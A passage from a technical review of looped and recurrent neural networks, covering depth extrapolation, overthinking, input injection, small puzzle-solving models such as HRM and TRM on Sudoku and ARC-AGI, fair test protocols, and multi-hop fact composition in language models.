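| 59×59 mazes | 0 | 0 | 97.3 |
| Harder chess puzzles | 61.2 | 78.8 | 82.7 |

The feedforward network's score of zero on 512-bit strings is limited evidence, because the network could not have solved them whatever it learned. It has about 124 layers, and each lets information travel one position further. The last output bit depends on all 512 input bits but can receive information from only about the last 125. A recurrent network needs roughly a hundred iterations before the first input bit can affect the last output bit. The 40-bit test in the earlier study is the fairer comparison because its deeper feedforward networks had enough layers to carry information across the whole string.

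On new chess puzzles as hard as those in training, the feedforward network solved 83% and the improved recurrent network solved 94%. On harder puzzles, the feedforward network's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the recurrent network.

### Forgetting the problem and overthinking

More iterations do not always help. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a maze that their network solved at the seventh iteration but got slightly wrong by the ninth. Bansal and colleagues call this decline overthinking. They found that the plain loop could fail completely when it ran for far more iterations than in training.

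One cause is that the plain loop receives the problem only once. Every iteration rewrites the state, so the network can't recover a detail once it is damaged. Input injection, which Bansal and colleagues call recall, fixes this by supplying the problem again at every iteration. They tested its effect by running networks on one 13×13 maze for 50 iterations and then replacing the state with one from a different maze. Networks with injection then solved the maze in their input in at least 97% of cases, while networks without it never did.

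The second cause lies in training. If the researchers always ask for the answer after 30 iterations, the network can learn behaviour that works only at a particular iteration. Progressive training removes the fixed count. For each batch of problems, the program draws two random numbers, for example 12 and 9. It runs 12 iterations without adjusting anything, runs 9 more, and compares the output with the right answer. Only the last 9 iterations contribute to the adjustment of the weights, so the network has to learn to improve a partial solution from wherever it finds itself. The full training loss is

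L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive

where L_full is the loss after all 30 iterations and α sets the balance.

Most of the improvement came from injection. On 512-bit strings, injection alone raised accuracy from 0% to 96.2%, while progressive training alone reached 11.3%. Using both gave 97.1% and cut the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy from 466 to 237. Progressive training mattered more on the 59×59 mazes, where it raised the accuracy of networks with injection from 82.7% to 97.3%. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. On one of these, the network ran for 2,000 iterations, or about 10,000 layers.

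These averages leave out training runs that did not reach 99% accuracy on the training problems. This cutoff excluded one in five of the maze networks with injection and about half of all the chess networks. The results show how well a loop can perform when training succeeds, but they overstate how often it does.

### When a loop settles on an answer

A small example shows why injection and stability both matter. Let the state be a single number s, and let the loop compute

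s(t+1) = a s(t) + x

where x is the input. A fixed point is a state that another repetition leaves unchanged, here s* = x/(1 − a). Subtracting it from both sides gives

s(t+1) − s* = a (s(t) − s*)

so every repetition multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a. With a = 0.5 and x = 3, the state goes from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6. With a = 1.1, the distance grows by 10% at each step and is 117 times larger after 50 steps, which is a simple form of overthinking. Now supply x only as the starting state and drop it from the loop. With a = 0.5, the state shrinks to 0 for every problem, so the network has forgotten the question.

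Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, extends this reasoning to real networks. There a matrix J takes the place of a. It describes how a small change in each entry of the state affects the next state. A fixed point attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below 1. If B describes how the next state responds to the input, the fixed point itself responds to the input by

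(I − J)⁻¹ B

Without injection, B is zero. Labovich proves that for almost all choices of weights, such a loop has only isolated fixed points, so the input can only select one of the points the weights have already determined. A loop with injection can have fixed points that vary smoothly with the input.

The third condition is that the range of weights satisfying the first two is not so narrow that training rarely finds them. Outer normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size after every iteration, widens this range.

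Labovich checked the theory on one-layer looped transformers, trained with up to 30 iterations of the loop and tested with 500, with ten runs per setting. On the harder chess puzzles, the best setting with injection solved 41.3%, compared with 17.2% for the best setting without it. The corresponding figures were 99.9% and 0% on 512-bit prefix sums, and 34.7% and 8.5% on harder Sudoku puzzles from a collection used in earlier work on small puzzle-solving models.

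The comparison with feedforward models is mixed. Transformers with 15 separate layers and more than ten times as many parameters practically tied the recurrent models on the harder chess puzzles, solving 40.5%. They solved almost none of the harder Sudoku puzzles, but they also solved less than 4% of new puzzles at the training difficulty. Because they had never learned the task, their failure on the harder puzzles is little evidence about extrapolation. Labovich left them out of the long prefix-sum test because their attention windows were too short.

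Stability also does not guarantee a correct answer. In a small check with five Sudoku puzzles per setting, one stable model settled on a fixed point in four, yet it solved none of the harder puzzles in the main test. The most accurate model in the check settled in only two. Labovich therefore describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The conditions are also local, so they do not show that the loop will get close enough to the right fixed point.

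For some tasks, a loop should not settle into a fixed state. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule at every tick. The correct state after 60 ticks is usually different from the one after 61, so the loop has to keep updating and stop at the right tick. Extra steps may eventually hurt even on problems with a single final answer. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves bounds for a loop that computes whether points in a network are connected. The learned rule spreads information further with each repetition, but it also eventually makes more repetitions harmful.

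Pretrained language models have so far shown less of this ability. *ARLoop* (2026) trained a looped language model with at most four repetitions and tested it with up to eight. The model's text predictions did not improve beyond four repetitions, even after the researchers trained additional parameters for the new ones.

### Three tasks with different outcomes

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* contains the most detailed recent comparison with feedforward transformers. Chen trained small looped transformers, with fewer than a million parameters in the repeated block, on three tasks and then ran each for more steps than in training.

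In the first task, the model must decide whether a directed path leads from one point of a graph to another. It was trained on paths of one to five links. A mask lets each point attend only to itself and its linked neighbours, so each repetition of the loop can move information across at most one link. As this limit predicts, the model solved paths of up to eight links when it had at least as many repetitions as the path had links, and with one fewer it did no better than chance. On ten-link paths, it performed at chance regardless of the number of repetitions.

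A feedforward transformer with separate layers scored 77% at six links and was at chance from eight onward. Over test paths of 6, 8, 10 and 12 links, the looped model averaged 75% and the feedforward model 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The looped model therefore only got from five links to eight. The comparison may also have been unnecessarily hard for the feedforward model, whose parameter count implies only five or six layers. If it used the same mask, it could not have moved information across eight links, and a version with 12 layers would have been a better test.

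On the other two tasks, recurrence saved memory by using fewer parameters, but the feedforward models extrapolated at least as well. In the first, models trained on logical expressions with brackets nested up to 8 deep had to evaluate expressions nested up to 14 deep. The looped model averaged 95% on the deeper expressions, and a fixed-depth transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters averaged 97%. In the second, models had to work out family relations from shuffled sentences. They were trained on chains of two to five relations and tested on chains of up to nine. The looped model averaged 60%, within two points of a fixed-depth transformer with four times as many parameters, and its accuracy was close to chance at nine relations.

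Chen also removed the features meant to stabilise the loop. The main one is a gate that initially keeps about 88% of the old state at each step. Over 16 steps, the direct path through the gate preserves 0.88¹⁶, or 13%, of the training signal, whereas a gate that kept half would preserve about 0.0015%. The gate mainly made results more consistent between runs. Without it, accuracy on the graph task ranged from 62% to 76% across runs, whereas runs with it hardly differed. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 71% when the gate was removed.

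A further experiment tested whether it helps to demand the right answer after every step, a common way to train deep iterative models. Chen used a wider network here, because the original width could not get past eight links under either method:

| Training signal | Ten-link paths, enough steps | Twelve-link paths, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 84% | 50.0% |
| Final answer, with 10% weight on all steps | 50% | 69.4% |
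| All steps equally | 51% | 65.4% |

After one step, no information can have crossed twelve links, so a network without a shortcut could only guess. The 69% score in the last column means that the network uses something else, perhaps how densely the graph is connected. Rewarding early answers encouraged such shortcuts, and the networks then failed on the long paths. Making the network wider improved extrapolation when training scored only the final answer, but not when it scored the answer at every step. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar failure with a loss that favoured early solutions. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell to 72%, and the networks solved no 59×59 mazes.

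### Learning when to stop

If harder problems need more steps, the network might learn how many to take. Dehghani and colleagues used adaptive computation time, in which the network produces a halting probability for every token after each step, and a token stops changing when the sum of its probabilities crosses a threshold. A penalty on the number of steps favors shorter runs. On questions about short stories, the universal transformer averaged 2.3 steps when the answer needed one fact, 3.1 for two facts, and 3.8 for three.

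Those questions were of the same kind as the training questions, but adaptive computation time failed on Chen's longer graph paths. The average number of steps at the two end points rose only from about 3 for one link to about 4.5 for 8 to 12 links, and accuracy was exactly 50% from eight links onward. The penalty had trained the network to stop after roughly the number of steps that training problems need. An average of 4.5 steps is clearly too small, although it is not a strict count of how far information travelled, because other points may keep updating after the end points stop.

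*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that many later models drop adaptive computation time, and that a successor, PonderNet, corrected a bias in how the earlier method learns how much computation to use. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that runs of the same looped model differ greatly in whether they extrapolate. To make extrapolation more consistent, it lets the model learn a random schedule of stopping points during training.

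### What feedforward networks can do about length

Some failures on long inputs come from a transformer's position encodings, the signals that mark the order of the tokens, rather than from a shortage of steps. A network trained on inputs of 40 tokens gets no training on the signal for position 150. Delétang and colleagues found that activity in a transformer's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150. Better encodings might therefore let feedforward networks extrapolate further, but the five that the team tried were not enough, even though two were designed for longer inputs.

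The format of the data can matter even more. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained models to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. Some models received each swap as a single token and others as a short sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model placed all five balls correctly:

| Model | Format of a swap | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
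|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One looped layer | One token | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One looped layer | One token | Absolute | 100 | 18.0 | 0 |
| One looped layer | Sentence | Absolute | 100 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Seven separate layers | One token | None | 100 | 28.1 | 0 |

With the same favourable format, the looped model extrapolated much better than the feedforward network. But the feedforward network with a favourable format beat the looped model with a poor one. Comparing a looped model from one study with a feedforward network from another could therefore favour either design, depending on the formats used. The researchers varied the format only for the looped model, so it remains unclear how much a feedforward network gains from a better format.

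The two designs used similar amounts of computation in training but not in the test. The loop ran once per swap, so it executed 15 layers for 15 swaps, while the feedforward network always executed seven. Giving the feedforward network twelve wider, separate layers raised its score on 11 to 19 swaps to only 38.1%. A loop of four layers at the same width scored 99.4% on those problems and 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, where it executed 80 to 160 layers. On 40 to 80 swaps, all the models were close to guessing.

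Successful looped models often have several such aids. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) combines the loop with input injection and leaves out position encodings. For one model in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the number of repetitions equals the input length in both training and testing, so the experimenter supplies the right amount of computation. In a good comparison, the feedforward network also has every one of these aids that it can use.

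One of those aids is letting the model write out intermediate steps. In principle, a feedforward transformer that writes down the arrangement after each swap needs more written steps for a longer sequence, but not more layers. But the text also gets longer, so the model must still find the right swap at positions it has not seen. Delétang and colleagues did not feed outputs back into the models in their main tests, and neither Chen nor Jung and colleagues gave their feedforward models a chain of thought. Their results therefore apply to networks that must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

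### A protocol for the test

A good test covers several problem sizes, starting with new problems of the training size. If a design fails on these, its score on harder problems doesn't measure extrapolation. The next sizes should be just beyond the training range, about twice the training size, and then larger until every model fails. For models trained on up to 10 swaps, these could be 12, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Where possible, the test should vary the number of required steps separately from input length, for example by adding irrelevant sentences. At least one feedforward network should have enough layers to carry information across the largest test problem.

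Researchers should decide how to set the number of steps before they look at any test answers. The rule can be a formula based on the input, such as one step per swap, or a large fixed number. It can also depend on the network's behaviour. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the output from the step at which the network was most confident, and a network can also be stopped when its state has almost stopped changing. If the rule needs tuning, researchers should tune it on problems of intermediate size and keep the largest sizes for the final test. The peak of a test curve is not a fair score, because finding it requires the answers. The same applies to learning rates and other settings. The best figures from Labovich quoted above are for the settings that did best on the hard problems themselves.

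Studies should train each design at least ten times, with different random seeds, and report every run. In one of Labovich's settings, accuracy on 512-bit strings averaged 90.0% with a standard deviation of 31.6, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give. At a learning rate about three times higher, the mean was 10.0% with the same standard deviation, as if only one run had succeeded. The mean alone doesn't show this pattern, and the best run alone gives no sign that any run failed. Three runs are too few, because a design that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed in all three about a third of the time. Researchers who exclude runs that failed in training should state how many they excluded.

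Tests should score whole answers as well as individual symbols, because a network that gets 99% of bits right, with independent errors, would produce a perfect 512-bit string less than 1% of the time.

For each problem size, a plot of accuracy against the number of steps should extend well past the number used in training and show the accuracy that guessing would reach.

| Shape of the curve | Likely explanation |
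|---|---|
| Rises, then stays near 100% | The loop reaches the right answer and keeps it |
| Rises, then falls | Overthinking |
| Rises, then levels off well below 100% | The loop settles on wrong answers for some problems |
| Stays at chance however many steps it runs | The learned procedure does not work at this size |
| Starts above chance before the needed information can arrive | The network uses a shortcut |

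## Separating recurrence from the training method: small puzzle-solving models

In June 2025, a recurrent network with 27 million parameters outscored several large language models on puzzles meant to test reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, credited its brain-inspired architecture, but they had also trained it in an unusual way. Other researchers have since removed or replaced parts of its design and training one at a time, which makes this model and its successors useful examples of how to trace a score to its cause.

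### Sudoku, mazes and coloured grids

Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles. Even a good solving program has to backtrack from a wrong guess 22 times per puzzle on average. Models train on 1,000 puzzles and are tested on about 423,000. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.

In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest route through a 30×30 maze, and that route is always more than 110 steps long. The dataset has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.

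ARC-AGI tests whether a solver can work out a rule from examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver must then apply the same change to a new grid, usually with two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, combines several rules in a task and is much harder than ARC-AGI-1.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

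The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has two modules, each a transformer with four layers. The low-level module f_L updates one state, z_L, and the high-level module f_H updates another, z_H, half as often:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle. The low-level module runs twice and the high-level module runs once, then this cycle repeats once. These six runs form a segment, and an output layer then converts z_H into an answer. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early, so its later steps do nothing. In HRM, each change to z_H gives the low-level module a new state to settle into.

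Each segment executes 24 layers. The model can run up to 16 segments, each starting from the previous segment's final states, so it can execute up to 384 layers in total.

To save memory, Wang and colleagues truncated backpropagation to the last run of each module. They justify the shortcut with the mathematics of fixed points. If a loop has settled, the exact effect of a small change in the weights on the final state includes the factor

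(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …

where J is the matrix from Labovich's analysis of stable loops. HRM keeps only the first term, I. In the one-number loop s(t+1) = a s(t) + x with a = 0.5, raising x by 1 raises the fixed point by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, but the shortcut gives 1. With a = 0.9, the true effect is 10 and the shortcut still gives 1. When the state has many entries, the shortcut can also get the direction of the change wrong.

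HRM also uses deep supervision. After every segment, the training program compares the current answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. It passes the states to the next segment but does not backpropagate through them into earlier segments. One puzzle can therefore lead to 16 adjustments, and the network learns to improve whatever partial answer it starts from. Bansal and colleagues used progressive training on mazes for the same purpose.

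Finally, the model learns when to stop. A small extra output estimates the value of stopping now and the value of continuing. Stopping earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This mainly saves training time. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM averaged fewer than two segments per puzzle during training but ran all 16 during testing.

HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, 74.5% of Maze-Hard, 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% of ARC-AGI-2. A transformer of the same size, with eight separate layers, answered directly and scored 0%, 0%, 21.0% and 0%. This control lacks both HRM's two-speed design and its repeated passes, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

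The direct transformer's score of zero on Sudoku also reflects the small training set. When Wang and colleagues trained on all 3.8 million available puzzles instead of 1,000, it solved 16.9%, and HRM solved nearly all. The "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance in their summary comes from this larger set.

### Taking the model apart

The organisation behind the benchmark then ran its own tests. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The first figure is nine points below the 41% on public tasks. ARC Prize considered this a large drop but not a sign that the developers had fitted the model to the public tasks. It then changed one ingredient at a time:

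| Change to HRM | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow two segments instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight segments instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' own examples | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make at most 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Comes within 4% of the best score |

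The result in the first row counts against the two-speed hierarchy, not against recurrence. The replacement transformer still ran for several segments and received its own earlier state each time, so it was a looped transformer. The comparison may even slightly overstate the hierarchy's benefit, because HRM used more computation than its replacement.

The loop's benefit came more from training on repeated refinement than from extra time on the test. ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 segments and stopped it after one on the test. It still beat a model trained with a single segment by more than 15 points, and running further segments on the test added less than that. Training this way may help because the network trains on each puzzle from several starting states. It would be useful to train the ordinary transformer with 16 segments and test it with one. It would then run as a feedforward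 network, so its score would show how much of the gain needs a loop during the test.

The last two rows concern the data. HRM trains on the example pairs from the test tasks, but not on the test answers. Every altered copy of a task, such as one with rotated grids or swapped colours, has its own identification code. The network's input is a code and an input grid, without the example pairs, so it has to learn during training what each code stands for. Trained on these tasks alone, it still reached 31%. Most of the score therefore comes from fitting the weights to the tasks in the test. The language models in the comparison had to work out each rule from the examples in their input.

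### A smaller network and a longer gradient

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). A single two-layer network replaces both of HRM's modules. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z, which correspond to HRM's z_H and z_L but don't rely on a theory about brain rhythms. In each round, the network updates z six times and then y once. A segment has three rounds, or 42 layers of computation, and backpropagation goes through the whole last round.

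Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed TRM in various ways and trained each version on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 5 million | 56.5% |
| TRM with 12 layers per segment instead of 42 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% |
| TRM with four stored layers and fewer updates | 10 million | 79.5% |
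| TRM without averaging its weights over training | 5 million | 79.9% |
| TRM with separate networks for y and z | 10 million | 82.4% |

The gradient makes the biggest difference. With HRM's shortcut, TRM trains the same weights and runs the same 42 layers, but the share of puzzles it solves is 31 percentage points lower. A researcher who had tried only the shortcut would have seriously underestimated how well this loop works. More repetitions also help, as the version with 12 layers shows, but only up to a point, since accuracy was 84.2% with 72 layers per segment.

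TRM's best Sudoku version has no attention. It learns a fixed set of connections between the 81 cells, which works because a Sudoku grid always has the same shape. The same design scored 0% on mazes. With attention, TRM scored 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM on all three.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that two layers beat four because a larger network overfits 1,000 puzzles, memorising details that don't carry over to new ones, but has no theory of why recursion helps so much. Overfitting is probably not the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that very deep transformers were still far from solving all the puzzles even with 3.8 million to train on, while HRM came close.

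### Two attempts at a fair feedforward control

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained several networks of similar size (25 to 28 million parameters) on the same Sudoku puzzles and tested them on 500 others. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM, and a universal transformer solved 48.4%. A transformer that made one pass never solved more than 0.4%.

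The comparison also included a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, which read the puzzle cell by cell and solved no puzzles. Recurrence over time doesn't help here because the hard part is revising the whole grid repeatedly.

The recurrent transformer's 51.4% is the best score among several saved versions tested on the same 500 puzzles. After two more epochs of training, it solved only 25.4%. Reporting the best score inflates the results for all the networks, but it can't explain a gap of 50 points. Depth might explain some of the gap, because the plain transformer executed eight layers and the recurrent one up to 128.

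Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, tried to match computation instead. On ARC-AGI-1, four layers run eight times got 40.0% of answers right with one attempt, while 32 separate layers of the same width got 23.75%, despite having eight times as many parameters. This result favours recurrence more clearly than most comparisons on language models, where deeper stacks usually won at equal computation. One likely reason is that the training set is small, so extra parameters help little.

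However, Gao and colleagues count only this inner loop of eight passes. Their models also have an outer loop of up to 16 segments, like HRM's. If the 32-layer stack ran in that outer loop, both models were recurrent. If it did not, the looped model could use up to 16 times as much computation in the test. Either way, the result is weaker evidence than "equal FLOPs" suggests.

The full Universal Reasoning Model (URM) scores 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, again with one attempt. Judging from the published figures, the plain looped transformer's ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 40.0% to 45.3% when backpropagation skipped the first two of the eight passes, then to 53.8% with a small convolution added. So almost 14 points came from changes other than the loop. Gao and colleagues also confirmed that backpropagating through too few passes lowers the score. A two-layer version scored 22.5% when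 backpropagation covered only the last pass and 39.1% when it covered the last six.

### Voting, codes and uncounted parameters

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the trained TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify its score. TRM solves 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle and chooses an answer by vote, which raised accuracy by 10.75 points over a single try. When the researchers replaced a puzzle's identification code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. TRM reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step.

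The models are also larger than they look, because the usual parameter counts leave out the codes' learned vectors, as Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*. Each code has its own vector of 512 numbers, and the ARC-AGI-1 training set has about 876,000 codes, so the vectors add roughly 449 million parameters. TRM's "7 million" counts only the network, and the total is about 456 million. A single puzzle uses only one of these vectors, so they add little computation. Still, they hold much of what the model has learned about individual tasks, and a claim about parameter efficiency should count them.

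A trained model needs more iteration at test time on some puzzles than on others. In Rodrigues and Kang's maze tests, 25% of HRM's routes were valid after the first segment, 89% after the second, and about 93% from then on. Its Sudoku answers kept improving over many more segments.

*Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar split with a shortcut that runs two loops instead of 16 and predicts the state the other 14 would have produced. With the shortcut, TRM's maze accuracy hardly changed, falling from 86.6% to 86.1%, and the CHARM solver's score on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 36.0% to 35.1%. But on Sudoku, the newer model InfiLoop fell from 92.3% to 71.5%, no better than stopping after two loops. The Sudoku result is therefore the best evidence in this group that a short computation cannot easily replace repeated steps.

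### Changing the training, changing the loop

Some successors keep the recurrence but change the training method. *One Step Forward and K Steps Back* (2026) introduced Denoising Recursion Models, which train on correct answers with noise added. Adding more noise makes the problem harder because the network has to work out more of the answer. The network removes the noise over several recursive steps, so it practises the gradual improvement it will need in the test. These models beat TRM on ARC-AGI, and they also beat the best open-source competitor when both used the same training data.

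Deep supervision also has a large effect on training time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) compared a puzzle solver called GRAM with a looped transformer that adjusts its weights only once, at the end of a run. On Sudoku-Extreme, GRAM took two hours to train and the looped transformer took 19. On ARC-AGI, the looped transformer would have taken an estimated 97 days, against five for GRAM. The single adjustment explains only part of the difference. Still, giving both models the same training time would compare their training methods as much as their architectures.

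InfiLoop changes the loop itself. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) observed in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* that TRM can overthink a Sudoku, solving it and then changing the correct answer to a wrong one. Among puzzles that both models solved, 19.7% of TRM's answers had become wrong 36 updates later, while all of InfiLoop's were still correct.

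In TRM, each new state replaces the old one. InfiLoop moves only part of the way:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) (z(t) − h(t−1))

γ(t) = e(t) / (βD(t−1) + e(t))

Here h is the state that the next step receives and z is the new proposal. The model gives each proposal a weight e, and D is the running total of earlier weights, which shrinks by a factor β at every step. If βD is 1 and e is 9 for the new proposal, γ is 0.9 and the state moves nine tenths of the way to that proposal.

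On average, γ was about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved and rose to 0.91 at the update that solved it, although the model had received no labels showing which proposals were correct. When Li and colleagues trained a version that weighted proposals only by age, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

InfiLoop has 7 million parameters, not counting the puzzle codes, and its headline scores are 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Li and colleagues also emphasise that it keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps (executed layers), but the gain at that depth is small. On a fixed set of Sudoku puzzles, accuracy was 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744, and 92.74% after 24,960. Raising the count from 3,744 to 24,960 added about 0.3 points for more than six times the computation. These figures are lower than the headline Sudoku score, which comes from the complete system with its own test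 procedure.

TRM's tendency to spoil solutions seems to vary between trained copies. In one comparison, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% when the depth quadrupled. In the longer test, a TRM that Li and colleagues had retrained still solved 83.65% after 24,960 layers. InfiLoop's repeated block also contains a convolution that TRM lacks, and a convolution had already helped URM, so the new link between steps doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models. Another model reached a similar score without that link. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) describes a 5-million-parameter model, built on TRM's architecture, whose Sudoku accuracy rose from 74.5% with 8 steps to 97.9% with 128.

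### One model for each kind of puzzle

The table gives the published scores in per cent. Parameter counts leave out the puzzle codes, and an asterisk marks scores from one attempt instead of two.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Feedforward control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 | Eight-layer transformer of equal size: 0, 0, 21.0 and 0 |
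| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 | Same control as HRM |
| TRM without attention | 5 million for Sudoku, 19 million otherwise | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | Same control as HRM |
| URM | 14 million | 77.6 | – | 53.8* | 16.0* | 32 separate layers: 23.75* on ARC-AGI-1, where a plain loop scored 40.0* |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 | None |

Comparing the five models within a column does not show what recurrence contributes, because all five are recurrent. HRM, TRM and URM also differ in size, gradients, stopping rules and test procedure, as Neri and colleagues note. The last column is the relevant one, but it contains little evidence. InfiLoop's own study compares it only with other looped models and a few language models from 2025, such as DeepSeek R1. Newer language models had already outscored the small solvers by October 2025, when Jolicoeur-Martineau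 listed Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

The case for recurrence is strong for iterative constraint solving. Sudoku requires many corrections to one grid that depend on one another, and every one-pass network of similar size trained on the 1,000 puzzles failed almost completely. We do not yet know whether a much deeper stack of layers with the same supervision would also fail on so little data.

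The scores are weak evidence about flexible reasoning. Each row covers one design, but researchers trained a separate network for each of Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, so the network that solves Sudoku cannot solve a maze. The Sudoku and maze tests also don't measure extrapolation, because they use new puzzles of roughly the same difficulty as those in training.

ARC-AGI comes closest to testing whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar rule, but the identification codes remove most of that difficulty. HRM cannot attempt a new task without more training. A better test would give the network the example pairs as input and use tasks that played no part in training. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that earlier versions, which read the examples, worked well on larger ARC-like collections, but that versions using the codes did much better on the small official one.

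## Testing whether a language model can combine facts without writing out steps

Unlike a Sudoku solver, which has the whole puzzle in its input, a language model often has to retrieve facts from its weights, and some questions require two of them. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to combine the facts that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. If it can first write "The performer is John Lennon", it can look up one fact at a time. Otherwise, it has to look up both before it produces the next token.

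Language models often fail to combine facts without writing out steps, even when they can state each fact separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can be worse at this, because they have more capacity to memorise shortcuts. It also cites a finding that the training data a transformer needs grows exponentially with the number of facts it must combine.

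### How a model can know both facts and still fail

Suppose a transformer has twelve layers and stores Lennon's marriage in layer 4. It correctly answers a direct question about Lennon's spouse because his name enters at the bottom and reaches layer 4. The longer question doesn't name him. If the model identifies the performer as Lennon only at layer 6, layer 4 can't use that result, because information only moves upward through the layers. The model would need a second copy of the marriage fact above layer 6 to finish the chain, and training is unlikely to produce one if the fact only ever appears on its own.

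A loop removes the obstacle. If the same twelve layers run twice, the first pass finds Lennon at layer 6 and the second passes that result through layer 4, which supplies Yoko Ono, so one stored copy of the fact is enough for both uses. The model still has to learn to represent Lennon in a form that layer 4 can use. *DiscoLoop* tries to help by feeding back both the usual state and a vector that resembles an ordinary word vector.

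Earlier work by Biran and colleagues, described in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026), provides direct evidence that results arrive too late in real models. The researchers copied the state from a late layer back into an earlier one. This repaired some failed two-hop answers, but only when they chose the best pair of layers for each question. A loop sends every late state back without anyone having to choose the layers.

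### A test with invented facts

Real facts make poor test material. A model asked for the spouse of the singer of *Imagine* may answer Yoko Ono because it saw the song and her name in the same article and learned to associate them directly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, and every entity and relation is a single token. The input gives a starting entity and two relations, and the model must name the final entity.

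The first experiment used 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. All the facts appeared in training as single-step questions. The researchers then set aside 5% of them and built 273,600 two-step training questions from the other 95%. One test had 3,000 questions that combined facts from the 95% in pairs not used in training. The other had almost 2,000 questions in which both facts came from the 5%, so the model had been trained on each fact alone but never in a combination.

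A four-layer block failed completely on facts it had never combined when it ran once per question, but succeeded when it ran two, four or eight times. It needed about 7,000 passes through the training data with two runs and about 2,000 with four. Training with four runs also took less wall-clock time than with two, even though each question required more computation.

The looped models learned in three stages: they first memorised the training questions, then learned to pair practised facts in new ways, and only much later learned to combine facts they had never combined in training. Anyone who had stopped training at the first stage would have concluded that looping did not help. Short training may also explain why the looped model in *DiscoLoop* still made errors on held-back chains. It ran its layers twice and trained for 3,000 passes, fewer than Kohli and colleagues needed for a model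 that also ran its layers twice, although the datasets differ.

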